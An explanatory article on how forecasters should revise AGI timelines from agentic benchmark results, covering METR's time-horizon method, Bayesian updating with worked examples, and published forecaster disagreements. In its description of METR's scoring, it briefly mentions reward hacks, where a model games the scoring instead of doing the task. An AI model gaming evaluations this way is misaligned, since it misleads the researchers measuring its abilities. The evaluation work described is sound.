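# How to update AGI timelines from progress on agentic benchmarks

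## What is being forecast, and what do agentic benchmarks measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as human experts, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Since 2025, much of the evidence forecasters use to revise their timelines has come from agentic benchmarks, which test whether an AI system can complete a multi-step task with tools, such as writing a program, running it and fixing any errors. The best-known results come from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take humans.

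To say how far a benchmark result should move an AGI forecast date, you need to know what the date refers to and what the benchmark measured. Journalists and forecasters have made mistakes about both.

### A timeline is a distribution

Someone who "expects AGI in 2031" usually thinks it could arrive in other years too. Their full forecast is a probability distribution, which gives each possible arrival date a share of the total probability. The mode, median or mean can summarize this distribution as a single date. The mode is the most likely year, the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, and the mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability.

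For a symmetrical distribution the three coincide, but AGI timelines are lopsided, since AGI can't arrive earlier than today and could arrive very late. Take an invented forecaster at the end of 2026:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 10% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| 2041–2100 | 20% | 100% |

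The mode is 2028. The median is spring 2031, when the running total passes 50%. The mean is mid-2039 if the probability is spread evenly within each row. Extending the last row to 2200 would move the mean ten years later, to 2049, without changing the mode, the median or the forecaster's view of the next decade. A forecast that puts even 1% on "never" has no finite mean. This is a good reason to quote medians, as most forecasters do.

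Readers have mixed these numbers up with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the scenario, AI coding agents speed up AI research so much that AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the point where AI research starts to feed on itself) slipped from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. A co-author's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which means about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster.

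Nine months later, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and others had compared its old mode with new figures of a different kind. It also conceded that it had never displayed its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Counting from the 2027 in the title overstates the change by another year.

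Some of the articles had used yet another number, which the project's website displayed by default. It was the date the forecasting model gives when each of its many uncertain parameters is set to its median, using the parameters of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The newspapers took it for Kokotajlo's opinion. Such a date can differ a good deal from the median of the full forecast, which comes from running the model many times with parameters drawn at random.

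### The target has to come first

A distribution over dates is only as clear as the event it describes. The AI Futures Project splits the approach to AGI into successive targets:

- Automated Coder (AC): the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that can take over AI research itself, which includes choosing what to investigate as well as writing the code.
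- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project means this one when it writes "AGI".

The project's 2025 forecasts used a "superhuman coder" milestone, which is similar to AC but somewhat stronger, so even its older coding dates aren't exactly comparable to the newer ones.

How much a piece of evidence should change a forecast depends on what is being forecast. A jump in coding ability is direct evidence about AC, but applying it to TED-AI also requires an assumption about how long the remaining steps take once AI does the coding. In his January 2026 forecast, Lifland started from a single model and moved its AC date about a year and a half later and its TED-AI date a year and a half earlier. He thought the model was too slow after AC because it left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy. If he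 had forecast only a vaguely defined "AGI", nobody could have told which of the two adjustments a new benchmark result should change.

Forecast targets also change over the years. The project's published history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians goes back to 2018, and its entries are based on quite different statements: a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, and a median date for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. When the entries are plotted as one line, some of its bends may come from differences in wording.

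The definition should also include the forecast's conditions. The AI Futures Project (2026) admitted in a later update that it had never settled whether its dates accounted for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they didn't. It now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a legal moratorium that delayed AC by two years would not refute the forecast.

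### Why agentic tasks

The older way to test a language model is to ask it questions and count the right answers. Scores on such tests climb quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in October 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. As scores approach the 100% limit, researchers write a harder test, whose scores can't be put on the same scale as the old ones. A model with a high score may also be of little use outside the test. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models beat humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

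Agentic tests require planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, which question-and-answer tests mostly leave out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early more often, 16 times against 8, though its failures came from harder tasks. A multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure the drop in repeated mistakes, which matters a great deal to whether an AI can do a day's work unattended.

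For AC, the test also resembles the target. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that METR's coding trend has flaws but calls it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

METR also contributed a way to measure tasks by how long a skilled human needs to complete them. This puts a 2019 model that manages two-second tasks and a 2025 model that manages two-hour tasks on the same scale, which has no upper limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. She works at METR, but forecasters elsewhere evidently agree, since many of them build on it.

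### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR estimates it in four steps.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven were software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, from the HCAST collection. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, from the RE-Bench set. A mid-length task might be to write a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). Each task has a success condition that a computer can check.

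Next, METR measures how long people take to do the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no timings and used its own estimates. The professionals start with no prior context, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

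Then the model attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it issue commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now runs each one six times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also check for reward hacks, which are attempts where the model games the scoring instead of doing the task.

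The final step is a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $p$ the model's chance of success. The fit chooses the other two numbers. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, set $p = 0.8$ and solve for the task length:

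$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If the slope is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon for the models they studied.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, had a much larger gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter. Two points are enough to reconstruct the curve, and they imply a slope of about 0.58:

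| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model's success rate declines so slowly that demanding a little more reliability means going back to far shorter tasks. A single curve also has to serve all lengths at once, so a few silly failures on one-minute tasks will flatten it and drag the 80% reading down. At 50%, Opus 4.5 set a record. At 80% it was about level with older models. A forecaster who had promised to update on "METR's time horizon" without naming the success rate could have reported a leap or no progress at all. (The 50% figure was itself very loose: METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.)

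People misread the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own, though AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than humans do. They also misread it as the longest task the model has completed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way before giving the correct procedure. But OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours.

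The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chances can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different absolute levels, so a two-hour horizon in coding doesn't imply a two-hour horizon in legal or clerical work.

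### Coding uplift and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. At 2x, a team does in one month what would otherwise take two. Uplift is closer to the definition of AC than the time horizon is, because nobody knows what horizon AC requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. But uplift is hard to measure, and estimates vary widely. In the later 2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2x. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4x. Kokotajlo estimates that AC corresponds to an uplift of about 20x. The project extrapolates uplift minus one, so that no help counts as zero.

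The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam likens it to a general IQ score for AI. Unlike an hour, an ECI point has no meaning by itself, so forecasters relate it to other quantities. Naam notes that, among the models METR has measured, an increase of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. In its later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 and the rate of increase at 15 points a year. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, for its models.

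### The latest horizons

By 2026 METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the best models. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable even with the enlarged suite. Naam gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. He also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models of late 2026 can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but Todd inferred this from AECI scores and didn't measure it on tasks.

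METR's next revision came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, and models were stronger at coding than at this kind of work. The METR horizons of 12 to 16 hours quoted above all come from the older suite, where a computer can check the answer.

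## How should passing or missing a milestone change the forecast?

A milestone is a result stated in advance, with a threshold and a date, such as "METR will measure a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours by September 2025". How far a pass or a miss should move the forecast depends mainly on how much more or less probable that outcome was if AGI is near than if AGI is far away. This matters more than how impressive the result sounds. A result that was equally probable in both cases should leave the forecast unchanged.

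### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take a forecaster who is undecided between a fast world, where AGI tends to arrive soon, and a slow world, where it tends to arrive late. If she gives the fast world a 30% chance, her odds are 3 to 7. Bayes' rule gives her new odds after an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid E)}{P(\text{slow}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{fast})}{P(E\mid \text{slow})}$$

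The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a pass is four times as probable in the fast world as in the slow one, a pass multiplies the odds by four, while a ratio of one would leave them unchanged.

A related rule, conservation of expected evidence, applies before the result is in. Let $A$ be any claim about arrival, such as "AGI arrives within five years". Your probability for $A$ today has to equal the average of the probabilities you would hold after a pass and after a miss, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is:

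$$P(A) = P(\text{pass})\,P(A\mid\text{pass}) + P(\text{miss})\,P(A\mid\text{miss})$$

If passing a milestone would raise your probability of AGI by a given date, missing it must lower that probability. The more likely outcome must also change your forecast less. If you are 90% sure of a pass, a miss must lower your probability of AGI by that date nine times as much as a pass would raise it.

The same rule determines which way the median moves. If passing the milestone would raise the chance of AGI by your current median date above 50%, and so move the median earlier, then missing it must lower that chance below 50% and move the median later. A forecaster who would shorten her timeline after a pass but dismiss a miss as noise is making a mistake, which she can catch before the result comes in.

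Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used this argument in a 2025 discussion of METR's original time-horizon study. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, had claimed that the study showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. Its trend implied that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks in about five years, or perhaps two and a half at the faster recent rate. Greenblatt replied that anyone who would have lengthened their timeline if the estimate had been 20 years must shorten it when the estimate is five. People who had expected an even faster trend don't have to shorten theirs. Another forecaster in the discussion roughly estimated that people who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower it a bit, people at 20–25% should stay about where they were, and people at 10% or below should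 probably raise it.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster considers a fast world, where the median wait for AGI is 4 years, and a slow world, where it is 12. Each world has a constant yearly chance of AGI, about 16% in the fast world and 6% in the slow, so the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/4}$ in the fast world and $1-2^{-t/12}$ in the slow. The forecaster gives the fast world a 30% probability. She thinks AI systems have an 80% chance of passing the milestone in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow.

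Her overall chance of a pass is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, which turns odds of 3:7 into 12:7. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 = ¼, which turns the same 3:7 odds into 3:28.

| | Before | After a pass | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this outcome | | 38% | 62% |
| Chance of a fast world | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| AGI within 5 years | 35% | 46% | 28% |
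| Median wait | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 10.8 years |
| Mean wait | 13.8 years | 10.0 years | 16.2 years |

Each five-year figure is the average of the two worlds' chances of AGI within five years (58% and 25%), weighted by the probability of being in each world. The median is the time at which the weighted chance that AGI has *not* arrived falls to one half. Before the result, the median is the solution to $0.3\cdot2^{-t/4}+0.7\cdot2^{-t/12}=0.5$, which is 8.4 years.

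The probabilities average back to the original 35%, since 38% of 46 plus 62% of 28 is about 35. The pass was the less likely outcome, so it moves the five-year figure by 11 points, while the miss moves it by 7. The mean waits also average back to their original value, but the weighted average of the medians is almost nine years, about five months more than the original 8.4. This is because a median is the point where a curve crosses 50%, and the average of two crossing points is generally not the crossing point of the averaged curve. You can check whether someone's planned updates are coherent by asking for their probabilities by a fixed date. Planned medians that don't average back to the original don't prove that the updates are incoherent.

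The example also assumes that the result is known immediately. A real milestone takes months to resolve, and the fact that AGI did not arrive during those months is also evidence.

### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explains why he made this kind of update after OpenAI released GPT-5. He was forecasting when AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development.

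At the start of the year he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, especially on programming tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and starting much larger training runs. He thought this might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the time he was writing. He considered that result plausible but did not expect it, so the miss was moderate evidence against such fast progress.

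GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.8 doublings short of the milestone. Progress had still been quick, with a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But the data were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth near the older rate. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large leap.

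| Full automation of AI R&D | Early 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Applying Bayes' rule backwards gives the likelihood ratios these figures imply. His odds on automation by 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, so he treated the year's evidence as nearly twice as probable if automation comes after that date as if it comes before. For 2033 the ratio is only about 1.2.

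He took ten points away from the years before 2029, moving five to 2029–2032 and five to 2033 or later. If 2029 arrives without full automation, the chance of getting it in the next four years is 25 out of 75 (33%) on his old numbers and 30 out of 85 (35%) on his new ones. He gave rounded figures, so the small rise means little, and he evidently changed almost nothing about his view of the 2030s. His 2033 figure fell entirely because he lowered the probability for the years before 2029.

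He made the cut entirely because so little time is left before 2029. To meet that date, AI systems would need an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by about the start of 2028. He gave that roughly a 25% chance, since the length of tasks they can complete would have to double every 96 days on average and he expected it to double every 170. At his expected pace, AI systems would reach that success rate in about four years. Automating all research engineering would then take around two more years at his median, even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI research might add 3 to 18 months. Even one year of ordinary progress would put 2029 out of reach, but 2033 would still be possible after several.

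With two worlds, the general rule is that the chance of arrival by a date $T$ changes by

$$\Delta P(\text{fast})\times\big[P(\text{by }T\mid\text{fast})-P(\text{by }T\mid\text{slow})\big]$$

The difference in brackets is largest at some point between very early dates, when neither world is likely to have AGI, and very late ones, when both probably do. Greenblatt's fast scenario would mostly have led to AGI by 2029, so missing it lowered the forecast most around that date. The largest drop doesn't come that early in every forecast. In the invented example, a miss lowers the chance of AGI within four years by 6 points and the chance within eight years by 8 points, because a constant yearly chance spreads AGI's possible arrival dates in the fast world over a long period.

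Greenblatt also gave an argument against his own update. Progress at or above the trend is evidence that the trend will last, and that AI didn't reach the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4. He thought this was a reasonable case for *raising* the 2033 figure, but that the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

Two worlds are too few to express this argument, because a steady year counts against both a takeoff and a stall. Here is an invented version with three:

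| World | Prior | Automation by 2029 | Automation by 2033 | Chance of a steady 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 20% | 70% | 90% | 20% |
| Steady | 50% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Stalling | 30% | 0% | 10% | 40% |

After a steady 2025, the chance of automation by 2029 falls from 19% to 12%, and the chance by 2033 falls from 46% to 44%. Suppose we change one entry, so that a steady year had only a 20% chance of happening if progress was about to stall. The 2029 figure still falls, to 14%, but the 2033 figure rises to 48%. The direction of the 2033 update therefore depends on how surprising a steady year would have been just before a stall. Greenblatt had some reason to think it wouldn't have been very surprising, because larger pretraining runs (the initial training on text) seemed to be giving weaker returns than before, and companies hadn't been scaling reinforcement learning for long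 enough to show that its returns would continue.

In the three-world version, the same news can also move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. With the likelihoods in the table, a sceptic who starts with 5% on the very fast world, 35% on steady and 60% on stalling would raise their forecast for 2033 from 28% to 33%.

One reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single release. Perhaps OpenAI had built GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible, and was keeping its effort for stronger models. In terms of Bayes' rule, the objection is that a disappointing GPT-5 was quite likely even in a fast world. If the chance of a miss in the fast world of the two-world example is 50% instead of 20%, a miss lowers the probability of that world from 30% to 21%, and not to 10%. That would be a good objection to an update on GPT-5 alone. It has less force against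 Greenblatt, who was also counting the rest of the year's models. (He revised again in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, after newer models came in well above his expectations.)

### What makes a milestone informative

A large likelihood ratio isn't enough to make a milestone worth watching. Here are three invented ones, for the same forecaster with 30% on the fast world:

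| Milestone | Chance of a pass, fast / slow | Fast world after a pass / miss | Uncertainty removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 80% / 20% | 63% / 10% | 27% |
| Nearly certain | 95% / 90% | 31% / 18% | 0.6% |
| Long shot | 5% / 0.5% | 81% / 29% | 1.7% |

A pass on the long shot has the largest likelihood ratio in the table, ten to one, but she has less than a 2% chance of seeing one, and a miss barely changes her forecast. A miss on the nearly certain milestone would be informative, but she will almost always see a pass, which barely changes her forecast either.

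The last column uses a measure from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the value of information of a question as the average change it would make to a forecast, counting both possible answers and weighting each by its probability. If $U$ is the ultimate question and $c$ is the event that might bear on it,

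$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Dividing by the value of learning $U$ itself gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer removes.

How much uncertainty a milestone removes depends on the ultimate question. The well-placed milestone removes 27% of the uncertainty about which world the forecaster is in, but only 2.4% of the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives within five years, because even someone who knew which world they were in wouldn't know the date. This is a reason to expect modest updates from any one benchmark result.

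McCaslin and colleagues tested whether experts could supply better questions than the ones people already forecast. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. Each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. These answers formed a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how far the forecast would move if an event occurred. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria, then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast.

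Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so their rankings don't apply to AGI arrival dates, but their method does. They compared some of their interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

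The factor of nine is rough because it comes from eight people making snap forecasts. It also reflects updates they *said* they would make, and the researchers plan to check in 2030 and later whether they make them. In the interviews, experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely ones, and the question writers sometimes had to loosen the conditions to make the events more likely. The same problem arises when choosing milestones for AGI forecasts. "An AI makes a major scientific discovery unaided" attracts more attention than "the best horizon doubles by June", but the second is the better test for most forecasters.

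Newman looked for indicators of AGI timelines in early 2025 by writing two scenarios and comparing them. By AGI he meant AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI gets better at neatly packaged problems with clear answers, but it is still having no earth-shaking impact in 2035. In the fast one, AGI could come at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Anything that differs between the scenarios is a candidate indicator, and his list included:

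- reasoning models improving on tasks without clear right and wrong answers
- agents working for hours, and eventually much longer, in open settings such as a company's internal network
- people actually using AI for long tasks, including people who aren't early adopters
- fewer silly mistakes, and more resistance to trickery
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models
- spending on data centres continuing to grow geometrically

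On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. Slow progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI wasn't close.

Starting from two scenarios is a good way to find large likelihood ratios, but most items on the list lack a threshold, so two people could easily disagree about whether agents had become "widespread". Newman acknowledged that inertia and regulation might delay adoption without slowing AI development, which makes low adoption weak evidence for the slow scenario. He thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that people outside the leading companies would be able to see it.

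Commenters discussed that last indicator. One gave about a 20% chance that, by January 2027, AI would do most of a research engineer's job and make a leading company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. This commenter thought that would clearly be a big step towards AGI, and asked whether it would change Newman's mind about AGI by 2030. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that research depends mainly on computing power and good judgment about which ideas to try, so much faster engineering might only double the overall rate. To someone with his view, tenfold faster engineering is compatible with a slow world, so its likelihood ratio is closer to one. The two traced their disagreement to whether scaled-up current methods could do the engineers' work, and whether cheap, fast engineering would greatly speed up research.

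Ruthenis also argued that language models had made no progress on innovation, since nobody could point to a real discovery by one. A reply pointed out that this would be true even if progress were rapid. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average human at innovation, and each major model since had closed the gap by one standard deviation. None of them would have discovered anything. With a milestone set at human level, forecasters can't tell steady progress from none until AI is almost there. Time horizons are more useful here because they register progress at every level.

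A numerical benchmark lets you set thresholds that correspond to rival hypotheses. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a prediction market, started from GPT-5's horizon and listed the growth rate each answer would require, so traders could see which view of progress each result would support. Reaching eight hours by the deadline required a doubling time of about seven months, and reaching twelve hours required about five months.

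The timing of a pass also matters, because an early pass is much stronger evidence of fast progress than one at the deadline. On January 14, 2026, Cotra made predictions for the year, and by February she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. If you only record whether AI passed a milestone by December, you give a pass in February the same weight as one at the deadline.

### Agreeing on the update in advance

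A forecast that consists of one distant date gives observers nothing to check before then. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but he thought it had only about a 6% chance of coming true and wished the company had added intermediate predictions. He tried to supply these himself by working out what progress through 2027 would have to look like for Anthropic to be right.

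Two people who disagree can do this together by assigning probabilities to the same events and seeing which event matters most to each of them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further and borrowing the whole structure of the other person's forecast, then filling in your own numbers. If your answer still differs from theirs, the disagreement must be in the inputs.

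In a few messages in the comments on *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cole Wyeth, a sceptic about language models, agreed on a milestone that would change both their forecasts. Kokotajlo asked Wyeth for a concrete scenario, because otherwise confirmation bias would tempt them both once some of *AI 2027* had come true and some hadn't. Wyeth predicted that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo gave them a 50% chance by mid-2028 and looked for a disagreement that would resolve sooner. He asked whether the longest time horizon METR had measured would level off over the next year or grow at least fourfold. Wyeth expected it to level off, though he was surer that it wouldn't grow sixteenfold in two years. Kokotajlo then agreed that his timelines would lengthen significantly if coding horizons fell behind METR's trend. Wyeth said that if the trend continued, he would become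 very worried that AGI was near.

A third commenter declined to join in. He could easily imagine AI beating METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months, but he didn't expect the same systems to be able to do a real engineer's day of work. He expected the trend to continue even in a world without AGI, so seeing it continue would hardly change his forecast.

The trend continued. OpenAI's o3, which came out around the time of the exchange, had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, more than six times as long, although the low end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is less than four times as long. In December 2025, Wyeth wrote that he increasingly trusted METR's trend to hold for a while and that he might lose a bet with Kokotajlo. But he thought such smooth growth was consistent with his view that agency is hard for AI.

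It's hard to judge whether that update was large enough, because neither man had said how far he would move his forecast. "Significantly" could mean six months or ten years. Some forecasters set the amount with a rule that lengthens the remaining wait in proportion to how far progress fell short of the expected pace. To use Bayes' rule, a forecaster has to write down three numbers beforehand: the probability of a fast world, and the chance of a pass in a fast world and in a slow one. The forecaster in the worked example could then have promised that a miss would move her median wait from 8.4 years to 10.8.

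## How is a benchmark trend turned into an arrival date?

If a benchmark score has been growing at a steady rate, a forecaster can extend the trend to the level she thinks AGI requires and read off a date. For time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially, the calculation is

$$\text{wait} = D\times\log_2\frac{H_{\text{required}}}{H_{\text{now}}}+G$$

Here $D$ is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The gap, $G$, is any further time between reaching the required horizon on the benchmark and AGI's arrival.

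Suppose the best model has an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, and AC requires one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 645-fold, which is 9.3 doublings. That takes 37 months at four months per doubling and 65 months at seven, before adding any gap. To get a full distribution instead of a single date, the forecaster repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs.

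The doubling time matters most, because each extra month in $D$ adds more than nine months to the wait. An error in the present horizon matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times changes METR's doubling times by less than 10%, but could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. In the example, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the arrival date by about four months, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts it by about five.

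The model's horizon and the required horizon must use the same success rate. Comparing Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon at 50% with a requirement set at 80% undercounts the doublings needed by two, since the model's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. The wait also starts at the model's release, so if the model is six months old, six months of the wait have already passed.

### How long does a doubling take?

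In their original study, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026 METR compared its original tasks with its enlarged suite. The last column applies the newer figures to the 9.3 doublings in the example:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Wait for 9.3 doublings |
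|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 60 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 40 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 27 months |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the 2019 row uses their old scores in both columns.)

The enlarged suite makes recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Switching benchmarks can matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems from open-source projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that SWE-bench's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take people, which would make early models look weaker and the trend steeper.

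Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn a job and start being useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 or mid-2031 (the paper gives both). If the 2024–2025 trend continued instead, AI could reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. The 80% interval covered noise in the data and choices of method, but not changes in the trend or differences between the tasks and real work, which they considered the larger uncertainties.

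The faster trend has been more accurate so far. A 207-day doubling time, starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, gives about 5 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 requires 3.8 more doublings, which would take until about May 2027 at four months per doubling, or until spring 2028 at 207 days.

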